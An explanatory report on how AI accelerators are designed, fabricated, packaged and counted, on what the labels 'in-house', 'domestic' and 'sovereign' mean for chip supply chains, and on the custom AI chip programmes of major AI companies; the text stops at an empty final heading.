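# In-House, Domestic and Sovereign AI Chips: What Has Been Claimed and What the Evidence Shows

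## How an AI chip is made, and where each step is done

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for doing the huge numbers of multiplications and additions that AI models require, many of them at the same time. Companies use these chips to train and run models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend do the same kind of work. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's.

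Companies and governments now often describe their AI chips as in-house, domestic or sovereign. The scope of these labels depends on how many separate steps go into a chip and who can carry out each one. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU that went on sale in late 2024, is a good example. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes one that the firm's engineers removed from a server and took apart. It contained two large pieces of silicon (dies) with Nvidia's circuits on them, along with eight stacks of memory from SK Hynix, a South Korean company. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had joined the dies and memory into one package.

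### Design

Nvidia, an American company, designs chips but has no chip factories of its own. Its engineers set the requirements, turn them into an abstract model of the circuit's logic, then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to translate that model into a physical layout. They also simulate the circuit and write formal proofs about parts of it, because a mistake in the manufactured chip is very expensive. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the design time for a cutting-edge AI chip at a year or longer.

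Three suppliers dominate chip design software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based unit of a German group. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, called "IP cores", instead of designing everything themselves. The most prominent licensor is Arm, a British company. Nvidia's Grace processor, which it usually pairs with Blackwell GPUs, uses Arm cores.

The design also depends on the factory. A fab gives its customers a process design kit, which contains the rules and data for one of its manufacturing processes, and engineers lay out the chip to fit. The finished layout is therefore specific to that process, and moving it to another process or manufacturer means redoing much of the physical design.

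### Printing the wafer

The layout goes to TSMC, which prints it onto silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. First, machines write the layout onto photomasks, which work like stencils. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through the mask. Developing the coating leaves a pattern of gaps, and etching removes the material underneath them. The fab repeats this cycle with different masks and materials, first to form the transistors and then to lay down the metal wiring above them. The whole sequence takes hundreds of steps.

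The fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for the finest layers, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Most of the equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting comes from the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and from Tokyo Electron in Japan. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced chips. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing heavily in Arizona and building in Japan and Germany.

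Manufacturers sell their processes under names such as "5nm" or "3nm", and the industry calls each generation a node. Until the 1990s the number roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off. The number has since become a product name. TSMC makes Blackwell dies on a process it markets as 4nm, but Epoch AI counts that process as part of TSMC's 5nm family and estimates its wafer prices on that basis.

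Transistor density is a better guide to how advanced a process is than its nanometre label. TSMC's N3P, a "3nm" process, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chips. Each transistor therefore has an average of about 4,500 square nanometres, equal to a square about 67 nanometres on a side, which is far more than the 3 in the label. The most advanced process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry, is labelled 7nm and fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. If the labels were lengths, the "3nm" process would be more than five times as dense as the "7nm" one, but it is only about twice as dense.

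### Yield

Not every die on a wafer works. A speck of dust or a slight misalignment can ruin a circuit, and the share of dies that escape is the yield. The simplest formula for it is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. The product A × D is the number of defects that an average die will catch. If defects land at random, the chance of catching none is e raised to minus that number.

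Because the relation is exponential, large dies have especially low yields where defects are common. For a die of 8 square centimetres, close to the size of one Blackwell die, the formula gives a yield of 67% on a mature process with 0.05 defects per square centimetre and 9% on an immature one with 0.3. (Both densities are illustrative, because manufacturers keep the real ones secret.) About 60 such dies fit on a wafer. At $17,500 per wafer, the price Epoch AI assumes for TSMC's 5nm family, a working die would cost roughly $435 on the mature process and $3,200 on the immature one. Halving the die's area would raise the yield to 82% on the mature process and 30% on the immature one, where each wafer would then give more than three times as much working silicon.

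A designer using a poor process therefore has good reason to keep dies small. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei moved from dies of about 665 square millimetres to about 400. The drawback is that each die is less powerful, or the package needs more pieces. Actual yields tend to be higher than the formula predicts, because defects cluster and designers include spare circuits to replace broken ones. Epoch AI assumes yields of 50 to 85% for advanced processes, with large dies at the lower end.

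A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 850 square millimetres. Nvidia had already come close to that limit with earlier chips, so Blackwell has two dies.

### Memory and packaging

A logic die can calculate only as fast as data reaches it. Leading AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of ordinary memory dies connected by vertical wires through the silicon and placed right beside the logic die. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specifications and benchmarks from a chip research firm, a B200 has 180 gigabytes of HBM and can move 8 terabytes of data a second. The H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2022, has 80 gigabytes and moves 3.35 terabytes a second.

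Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. HBM is the most expensive part of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that it made up 60% of what the four largest AI chip designers spent on components in 2025 ($31.5 billion out of $52.1 billion), while the logic dies cost $7 billion. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) calculates that HBM also uses about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory.

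The next step, advanced packaging, combines dies and memory into a chip. In TSMC's method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), the parts sit side by side on an interposer, a layer with far denser wiring than any circuit board could hold. Blackwell uses a newer variant, CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges carry the densest connections. A failure at this stage is costly because the good dies and memory in the package are scrapped too. Failures have become rare, however. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that more than 98% of packages succeed.

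TSMC controls nearly all CoWoS capacity, most of it in Taiwan, so even a wafer made in Arizona may have to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging. ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States take on overflow work, and Intel has a competing packaging method, EMIB, which Google and Amazon have begun to adopt for some of their chips.

The interposer sits on a substrate, a small multilayered board that spreads the chip's contacts far enough apart to connect to a circuit board. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists Unimicron of Taiwan and Ibiden of Japan among the substrate suppliers.

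### Testing and assembly

Technicians test the dies before packaging so that they don't waste good memory on faulty ones. They test the complete package afterwards, including a "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make most of the testing machines. Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting a printed wafer takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more.

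*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that the chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000.

Most of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs reach data centres in racks of 72, together with 36 Grace processors, the switches that link them, and the power and cooling equipment. Taiwanese contract manufacturers dominate rack assembly, the last stage. The website Penchan, which draws on Nvidia's list of partners, names Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron among them. They have plants in several countries, including Mexico and the United States, and a rack assembled in one country can hold chips from another.

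### H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in power that a count of units means little. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents. In the definition that You and colleagues use, the yardstick is the peak number of operations a chip can perform each second on 8-bit numbers:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit rate of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit rate of an H100)

An H100 is rated at about 1,979 trillion operations a second and a B200 at about 4,500 trillion, so one B200 counts as roughly 2.3 H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of one. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, which come to 23 million H100-equivalents.

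The H100-equivalent is based on a chip's rated arithmetic speed and leaves out much else that affects performance, including memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic rating as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and moves data over 40% faster. These differences matter a lot for a chatbot, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again to produce each new word, and its arithmetic units often sit idle while it does.

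H100-equivalents also leave out networking and software. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the venture capital firm Wing, collects measurements on chips that are identical or have equal ratings. In one comparison, a change in bandwidth alone raised output by a factor of 1.9, and in another, a change in software alone raised it by a factor of 19. These are individual cases chosen by an investor, but the omissions also affect world totals. Epoch AI's Jason Li has built an index that adds memory and communication between chips to the arithmetic, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). Using that index, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents remain the most widely available common unit and are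 adequate for gaps of ten or twenty times, but they are unreliable for a gap of 30%.

### Why a count of wafers can mislead

Wafers per month, the figure usually reported for chip factories, can be a poor guide to AI chip output. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its production of advanced logic dies, meaning those made on 3nm to 5nm processes. In a later version of the estimate, the shares are slightly lower, at about 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic.

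TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, and the designers do not publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimated its figures from revenue, wafer prices, die sizes and analysts' reports. Its estimate of Nvidia's share of HBM, 69%, almost matches the 68% from the market research firm TrendForce, and the gap between 90% and 12% is much too wide for estimation errors to explain.

Most of the other advanced wafers became processors for phones and computers. Apple alone probably used more wafers from TSMC's 3nm family than the four AI designers together. A new fab with an advanced process may therefore add nothing to the supply of AI chips. Even if it makes AI dies, they can't be used without memory and packaging capacity. The number of chips per wafer also varies with the design. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3nm wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for about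 0.7 million of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPUs, if there were enough memory and packaging capacity.

Logic capacity is no longer plentiful, as it was in 2025. Rubin, the latest TPUs and Trainium3 all use 3nm processes, and Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Those shares include the processors and network chips in AI servers but exclude 5nm, so they are not directly comparable with the 12%. Chiam and colleagues also thought in March that packaging was becoming easier to get, but by September TSMC was short of 3nm, 2nm and packaging capacity, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). An extra advanced wafer is therefore worth more to the AI industry than it was a year earlier, but it still needs HBM and a packaging slot, which are both scarce.

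## What "in-house", "domestic" and "sovereign" mean, and what counts as evidence

An AI chip depends on companies in many countries, so a label such as "domestic" can be accurate for one step of production and wrong for the next. Four questions need separate answers:

- Who designs the chip?
- Who owns the fab that prints it?
- In which country does the fab stand?
- Who could stop production?

"In-house" refers only to a chip's design. The company designed the chip, alone or with a partner, and usually pays a foundry to make it. "Domestic" may refer to the fab's location or its owner's nationality. "Sovereign" suggests that no foreigner could stop production, but companies and governments use the word much more loosely.

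Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record both what each country's firms supply and what happens on its territory. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnam hosts four, while its companies supply one. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control.

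Ownership, location and control can lie in three different countries. SK Hynix, a South Korean company, makes about 40% of its DRAM (the main working memory of computers) in Wuxi, China, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout*. The fab needs American equipment, so the US government has some control over it. SK Hynix could for a time import this equipment without individual licences, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) announced the end of that exemption. The US government intends to grant licences for running existing fabs in China but not for expanding or upgrading them, and eeNews Europe reports that the approvals will be reviewed every year from 2026.

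Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over certain goods, including equipment, that foreigners make with American technology. Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade magazine, notes that Washington has already used the rule to restrict ASML's business in China. A dozen companies and governments may each be able to stop production of a chip, even though it has one designer and its wafer comes from one fab.

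### Uses of the word "sovereign"

Nvidia has been one of the main promoters of "sovereign AI". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris conference in November 2023 that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI" (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*). Nvidia sells data centres full of its own GPUs under this name, often to national telecoms companies. These sales reportedly bring in about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. The buyers gain a say over who runs the machines and where the data stays, but they still need Nvidia for the chips. In June 2025 Huang complained that Britain had no AI infrastructure of its own. Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, called the criticism "somewhat self-serving", because Britain would fill such data centres largely with Nvidia's chips.

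Governments mean different things by "sovereign". In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's leadership, to master high-end chips and build AI hardware and software that are "independent/indigenous and controllable", as translated in DigiChina's *Forum*. This comes close to saying that foreigners should be unable to stop production. The American government means almost the opposite. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, the White House science adviser Kratsios (2026) said that a country has real sovereignty over AI when it owns "best-in-class technology" and its citizens gain from it. He urged his audience to buy American systems, saying "They build it; it's yours", and called complete self-containment unrealistic for any country.

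Ownership does not determine who controls the supply, though. Meinhardt and colleagues note that US export controls on Nvidia chips considerably delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and a country that already has its chips will need permission again for the next generation. Chavez (2026) wrote in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* that Washington was "offering partners AI sovereignty on its terms".

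The European Union is trying to depend less on other countries for chips, but in June 2026 the European Commission's *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0* (2026) acknowledged that it still relies on them for advanced chipmaking and chip design. One of the proposal's aims, as summarised in the European Parliament's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), is "indispensability", which means making other countries depend on Europe. The French AI company Mistral described a more modest goal that month. According to Fortune (2026), its co-founder Timothée Lacroix told a conference, "Today it's really about getting control where we can." He thought it was a bit early for Mistral to design its own chips.

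A few companies sell "sovereign chips". Meinhardt and colleagues list SiPearl and Rapidus as examples. SiPearl designs processors in France but relies on TSMC to make them. Rapidus is setting up a Japanese-owned foundry in Japan but needs ASML's machines. Both projects reduce some kind of dependence, but a foreign company could still stop production at either one.

### Strict and weaker senses

Strictly, a chip is sovereign if its makers could keep producing it after foreign suppliers and governments cut them off. People also commonly use "sovereign" in three weaker senses, to mean legal jurisdiction, bargaining power or a second source.

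Jurisdiction means that a country's own laws and courts apply. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* puts it near the bottom of a scale for cloud services that runs from SEAL-0 to SEAL-4. At SEAL-1, EU law formally applies, but non-EU companies keep exclusive control. SEAL-4 requires "no critical non-EU dependencies", which is nearly the strict sense. A service's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any of eight objectives, so good legal protection can't make up for foreign hardware.

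The European Commission used this scale to award €180 million of cloud services to four providers in April 2026, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). It required only SEAL-2, a level at which a service may keep running after a break with a foreign technology supplier, but without updates or security patches. The Commission concedes in its guidance that SEAL-4 is not relevant today because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware.

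More than one country can have jurisdiction over the same data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, explains that a government can claim authority over a data centre abroad through the company that operates it. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, therefore look at the data centre's location, its owner's nationality and the chip vendor's nationality. A data centre in Paris with an American owner and Nvidia chips would be French by location but American by ownership and chip vendor.

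Bargaining power is the ability to hurt whoever might impose a cut-off. It makes a cut-off less likely but doesn't keep a fab running if one happens. A second source is an alternative supplier, and it helps only if both suppliers don't withdraw together. Having a second source can also weaken control. Malaysia hosts both American and Chinese cloud companies so that neither superpower can easily coerce it, but Huynh (2026) points out in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* that this potentially exposes data in Malaysia to both American and Chinese law.

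### Is sovereignty a myth?

Critics argue that no country can have sovereignty in the strict sense. *The myth of AI sovereignty*, a World Economic Forum essay first published in *Foreign Policy*, starts from how few companies supply each critical input. ASML's EUV machines cost roughly $380 million each and depend on Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. The ultrapure silicon for wafers comes from a few companies, with crucial plants in the United States, Germany and Japan. The supply of high-bandwidth memory is similarly concentrated.

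The essay also argues that these companies improve together. Better lithography allows new chip designs, which need faster memory, so a country that copies one of the suppliers has to match technology that keeps improving. China has spent $150 billion, partly on replicating ASML's technology, and is still several generations behind in lithography. Europe's 2023 Chips Act also "did not result in an independent semiconductor industry", according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?*. The essay concludes that each country should try to become indispensable at something, as the Netherlands did with ASML.

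This argument is convincing for the most advanced chips. But sovereignty in the strict sense depends on whether production would continue, and a country that has lost access to Nvidia's GPUs may still find a much worse chip useful. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* makes this point about deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older technology that China is trying to master. A fully Chinese DUV machine would protect the country's foundries from foreign governments' decisions, even if its yields were poor and the chips expensive.

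The leverage a country gets from making an indispensable product also has limits. ASML has no competitor in EUV lithography, yet Washington has repeatedly got the Dutch government to restrict what the company sells to China. A monopoly gives a country less leverage over an ally that supplies technology for the product than over the customers who buy it.

Others reply that partial control is worth having. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, agrees that even the United States and China can't be self-sufficient in AI but thinks "certain levels of control and leverage are possible". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers think about "strategic partial sovereignty" because countries build AI systems from both domestic and foreign parts. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues for a deliberately small amount of domestic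 capacity to back up a country's rules.

The value of partial control depends largely on time. If a country has a two-year stock of parts and needs three years to develop a substitute, it faces a gap of one year instead of three. If the substitute would take ten years, the same stock still leaves a gap of eight. Leverage is harder to value because both sides may have it and supply can still stop, as happened with the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025.

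### Four hypothetical chips after a cut-off

Suppose that on a single day all foreign suppliers and governments stop sending a country chips, parts, materials, tools, software and engineers. The number of chips that its manufacturers can still complete by time *t* is

N(t) = the smallest value, over all inputs i, of (Sᵢ + Rᵢ(t)) ÷ uᵢ

where Sᵢ is the stock of an input on the day of the cut-off, Rᵢ(t) is the amount that domestic suppliers can add by time *t*, and uᵢ is the amount that each chip needs. The scarcest input sets the total. If domestic suppliers can't make it at all, output ends when the stock does. For example, a manufacturer that completes 50,000 chips a month, with eight memory stacks in each, and has 2.4 million stacks in its warehouse can complete 300,000 chips, which is six months' production. A chip is sovereign in the strict sense only if domestic supply of every input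 can continue indefinitely.

The table applies this test to four kinds of chip. For the chip with foreign memory, it assumes everything else is domestic, including the tools and their maintenance.

| Chip | After one month | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed at home, made abroad (such as Google's TPU) | Only chips already in the country | The rest of any stockpile | Nothing, unless a domestic fab has taken over |
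| Made at home in a foreign-owned fab (such as the Blackwell dies from TSMC's Arizona fab) | Close to normal, if memory and packaging are also available at home | Less, as tools go without service and spare parts | Little or nothing, unless local engineers can maintain the tools and run the process |
| Made at home with foreign memory (such as Huawei's Ascend 910B) | Normal output | Normal output only if the memory stock covers the year | Slower chips with domestic memory, or none |
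| Made at home from stockpiled foreign parts (such as early units of Huawei's Ascend 910C) | Normal output | Depends on the stock | Nothing, except from an enormous stock |

When a chip is made abroad, much depends on how much warning its designer gets before supplies stop. Baikal Electronics, a Russian company that relied on TSMC, got almost none. TSMC halted supplies to its Russian customers almost immediately after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). Baikal's chief executive says the company had received about 60,000 of the more than 200,000 processors it ordered. More than 150,000 others, finished or partly finished, are still in Taiwan, and Baikal hasn't got its money back. These figures, reported in www1.ru's *Taiwan's TSMC "Threw" Russian Processor Developer Baikal in 2022* (2025), are the company's own. But Meduza's *Foreign manufacturers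 stop delivering 'Russian' Baikal and Elbrus microchips to Russia* (2022) reports that Russia's digital minister also complained in 2022 that processors ordered by Russian firms had been made but never arrived.

The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's Kirin phone processors on 15 September 2020, according to Asia Times. Huawei stockpiled chips during the sixteen months in between. Revenue at its chip design arm, HiSilicon, still fell from $8.2 billion in 2020 to $1.5 billion in 2021, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's semiconductor ambitions take a hit*. HiSilicon's share of the world smartphone chip market peaked at 16% in 2020, TechNode (2022) reports. By the third quarter of 2022, about two years after TSMC stopped production, it was zero. The research firm Counterpoint concluded from sales data and enquiries among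 distributors that the stockpile had run out, according to SiliconANGLE's *Huawei has finally depleted its stockpile of advanced chips for smartphones* (2022). In August 2023, almost three years after the cut-off, Huawei released a phone with a new processor made by SMIC in China.

A government can seize a foreign-owned fab on its territory but not the fab's suppliers abroad. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple chips for cars. It makes the wafers in Europe and packages many of them in Dongguan, China. The Dutch government took control of the company in the autumn of 2025, and by the end of October Nexperia had stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant, as Hajdari (2025) reported for Euronews. Two weeks later the plant expected to run out in early to mid-December, according to TrendForce's *Nexperia China Wafer Stock May Run Out by Mid-December* (2025). Some carmakers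 then reportedly bought wafers from Nexperia in Europe and shipped them to China themselves (Automotive Logistics, *Carmakers take matters into their own hands to address Nexperia semiconductor shortage*). They could do this because the company, rather than a government, had stopped the shipments, whereas the same workaround would be a crime under export controls.

It's less clear how long a fab can run without foreign maintenance. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned in 2024 that a service ban might make ASML's advanced DUV machines in China inoperable the next year. That may be too pessimistic, because SMIC produced Huawei's new processor in 2023, after American toolmakers lost permission to service the most advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022. But SMIC could still get help from ASML, so its experience is only evidence about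 a partial cut-off.

Chips made with stockpiled imported parts are the easiest to misjudge. Their production may look like that of a fully domestic industry for the first month, and perhaps the first year. Rising sales can even be a bad sign, because they use up the stockpile faster.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Outsiders rarely know what a manufacturer has in its warehouses, so they have to rely on less direct evidence. The rows in this table from announcement to volume production are ordered from the weakest to the strongest evidence that a fab makes AI chips. The remaining rows cover evidence about finished or traded goods. Among these, a teardown is the best guide to where parts came from.

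| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Someone wants the project, and perhaps its budget | Whether anyone will build it |
| Permit or securities filing | Permission to build; past spending, contracts and suppliers | Whether the plans will come true |
| Installed tools | An upper limit on what the fab could print | Whether the tools work together yet, and what they will make |
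| First wafer | The fab can print the design | Yield, cost and speed |
| Volume production, with figures | Wafers or working dies per month | Whether there is enough memory and packaging to finish the chips |
| Teardown | Who made the parts in one particular unit | How many units exist, and whether others have the same parts |
| Customs record | The type and value of goods that crossed a border | Smuggled goods, and often which chips are AI chips |
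| Working data centre | The chips exist and run; its power use limits how many there can be | Where the chips came from |

Announcements are weak evidence because companies can easily cancel the projects they announce. Intel, for example, dropped its planned fab in Magdeburg, Germany, to save money after long delays, according to the consultancy BCG. Securities filings are better evidence because a company can face lawsuits or penalties for false statements in them. But US law gives companies considerable protection for forecasts that carry suitable warnings. A filing is therefore much better evidence of what a company has spent than of when its fab will open.

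Equipment doesn't produce good chips as soon as it is installed. "Stabilization takes months," an industry source told Asia News Network. Producing a first wafer also doesn't establish a supply of chips. A wafer might hold 60 dies the size of Blackwell's, but at 0.3 fatal defects per square centimetre, only about five would work. At that defect rate, 10,000 wafers a month would give about 54,000 working dies, compared with 400,000 at 0.05 defects per square centimetre. A claim of "volume production" that doesn't give the number of working dies could describe either output.

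Researchers can check teardowns and customs records against each other. TechInsights could tell that the memory in the B200 it took apart came from SK Hynix, but a single chip doesn't reveal Nvidia's other suppliers or how much it buys from each. Customs records cover whole shipments, but their categories are broad. Customs authorities also differ on whether a chip originates where a fab made the wafer or where another plant packaged the chip.

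None of this evidence is enough to show who could stop production. That requires a list of every critical input, its suppliers and the stock on hand, which companies usually keep secret. Even a large customer has trouble getting reliable answers. The European Commission asked bidders in its cloud tender 43 questions, 19 of them about every technical layer of the service, and reported that checking their statements about themselves still took "significant effort".

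## Chips that AI companies design and TSMC makes

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all design their own AI chips, and TSMC makes all of them. The industry calls these custom chips, or ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), to distinguish them from the "merchant" GPUs that Nvidia and AMD sell to anyone. Google has been developing its chips with Broadcom, an American chip company, since 2014. OpenAI's first chip began shipping in 2026.

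### The five programmes

The table is current as of early December 2026. Most of its information on partners and processes comes from Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

| Company and chip | Design partners | TSMC process | In use or shipping | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Broadcom, MediaTek | 3nm (Ironwood) | Ironwood, TPU 8i | TPU 8tx and 8i Max, 2027 |
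| Amazon Trainium | Marvell, Alchip | 3nm (Trainium3) | Trainium2, Trainium3; Trainium3SR in limited preview | Trainium4, second half of 2027 |
| Microsoft Maia | Marvell | 3nm (Maia 200) | Maia 200 | Maia 300, 2027 |
| Meta MTIA | Broadcom and others | 7nm and 5nm; newer chips reportedly 3nm | MTIA 100 and 200; newer chips ramping up | Arke and Astrid, 2027 |
| OpenAI's chip | Broadcom | 3nm, later 2nm | First generation shipping | 10 gigawatts of chips over several years |

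Google is the furthest along. Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, performs 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 2.3 H100-equivalents, about as much as Nvidia's B200. Broadcom has also begun production shipments of an eighth-generation chip, the TPU 8i, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, called it at least comparable to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin, though he has an interest in saying so. Dotson's *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (2026) reports that Google added two more versions to the family in November 2026, but Kitson's *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition* (2026) gives their launch date as 2027.

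Google now supplies TPUs to other companies. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of them, and Google began to record revenue from direct TPU sales in the quarter that ended in June 2026, according to GDN Online. The TPU is an in-house chip only for Google, since Anthropic gets it from an outside supplier, as it would an Nvidia GPU.

In December 2025 Amazon announced that it had installed more than a million Trainium chips, and Anthropic was already using roughly 500,000 of them at a campus in Indiana. Trainium3 became generally available that month. According to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026), Amazon now plans to sell Trainium3 to outside customers in 2027 as well as renting it out. In May Tom's Hardware gave Trainium4's date as late 2026 or early 2027, but Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, now expects the first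 systems in the second half of 2027 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

Microsoft's Maia 200 came online in an Iowa data centre in January 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft rolls out next generation of AI chips, aims at Nvidia's software* (2026). It runs OpenAI models and Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Microsoft plans a much larger deployment of its successor, the Maia 300. Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026) reports the company's figure of potentially more than a million chips in 2027. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to make the Maia 300 the main system for running AI models in its own products.

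There are reasons to treat the figure of a million chips as an ambition. Two months earlier, the technology news site The Information had reported that Microsoft was negotiating with TSMC for capacity to make just over 300,000 chips for 2027, with a million as a later goal. Microsoft disputed those figures, according to Brandsit's *Microsoft is preparing Maia 300*. The Next Web (2026) warned that component supplies could keep the company from reaching a million. The picture published with Microsoft's own technical account, Borkar and Dighe's *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (2026), shows a prototype.

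Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, and in March 2026 it presented four new generations for deployment through 2027. According to an internal memo that Reuters saw in July, one new chip, code-named Iris, was to enter production in September after six weeks of testing without major problems. TSMC manufactures Iris, and Meta was already using earlier chips of its own, although The News International's *Meta to double AI compute to 14 gigawatts by 2027* (2026) described Meta as "preparing to manufacture its own AI chip for the first time". In September Tan said shipments of Meta's chips were increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) reports that Meta was by then testing Arke, one of two chips it plans to deploy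 in 2027.

OpenAI and Broadcom agreed in October 2025 to build 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators, with the first deployment due in the second half of 2026. CRN reports that Broadcom has started shipping the first generation, though the chips may take months to start running in a data centre. So far OpenAI has mostly used Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates the company's computing power by converting its power capacity in megawatts into a number of Nvidia GPUs.

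### How a company and its partner divide the work

In a typical partnership, the AI company decides what the chip should do and designs most of its logic, and the partner does most of the physical layout. The partner also contributes difficult circuits, such as those connecting the chip to memory and other chips, plans the packaging, and usually places the orders with TSMC. The division of work varies, and the contracts are secret. Amazon does much of the work itself through Annapurna Labs, an Israeli design company it bought in 2015, with support from Marvell and Alchip.

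Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* prices TPUs at what Google pays Broadcom for them. When Epoch AI calculates who uses the world's wafers, memory and packaging, it attributes a TPU's share to Google, because Google designs the chip (Epoch AI's *Methodology*). TSMC's order book would list the same chip under Broadcom's name.

Broadcom and Marvell have roughly 95% of the market for this kind of design work, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of Broadcom's strength lies in packaging. A conventional CoWoS package holds roughly 2,500 square millimetres of silicon. Broadcom's newest method stacks dies face to face before placing them beside the memory, which allows more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon and up to twelve stacks of HBM. Broadcom also supplies networking for Google's AI racks, and in April 2026 the two companies signed a long-term agreement covering future TPU generations (City AM's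 *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*). Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking reached $16.7 billion in a single quarter, more than triple the figure a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

A company that designs its own chip to escape Nvidia may therefore come to depend on Broadcom. Some companies are trying to limit that dependence by using several partners. Google already works with the Taiwanese firm MediaTek and is adding other partners for its tenth-generation TPU, according to *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026). Meta's partners include Broadcom, Qualcomm, Arm and MediaTek, according to *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* (Liu, 2026). Having several partners helps both companies negotiate design fees, but all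 these partners would normally send the finished design to TSMC.

### Why companies design their own chips

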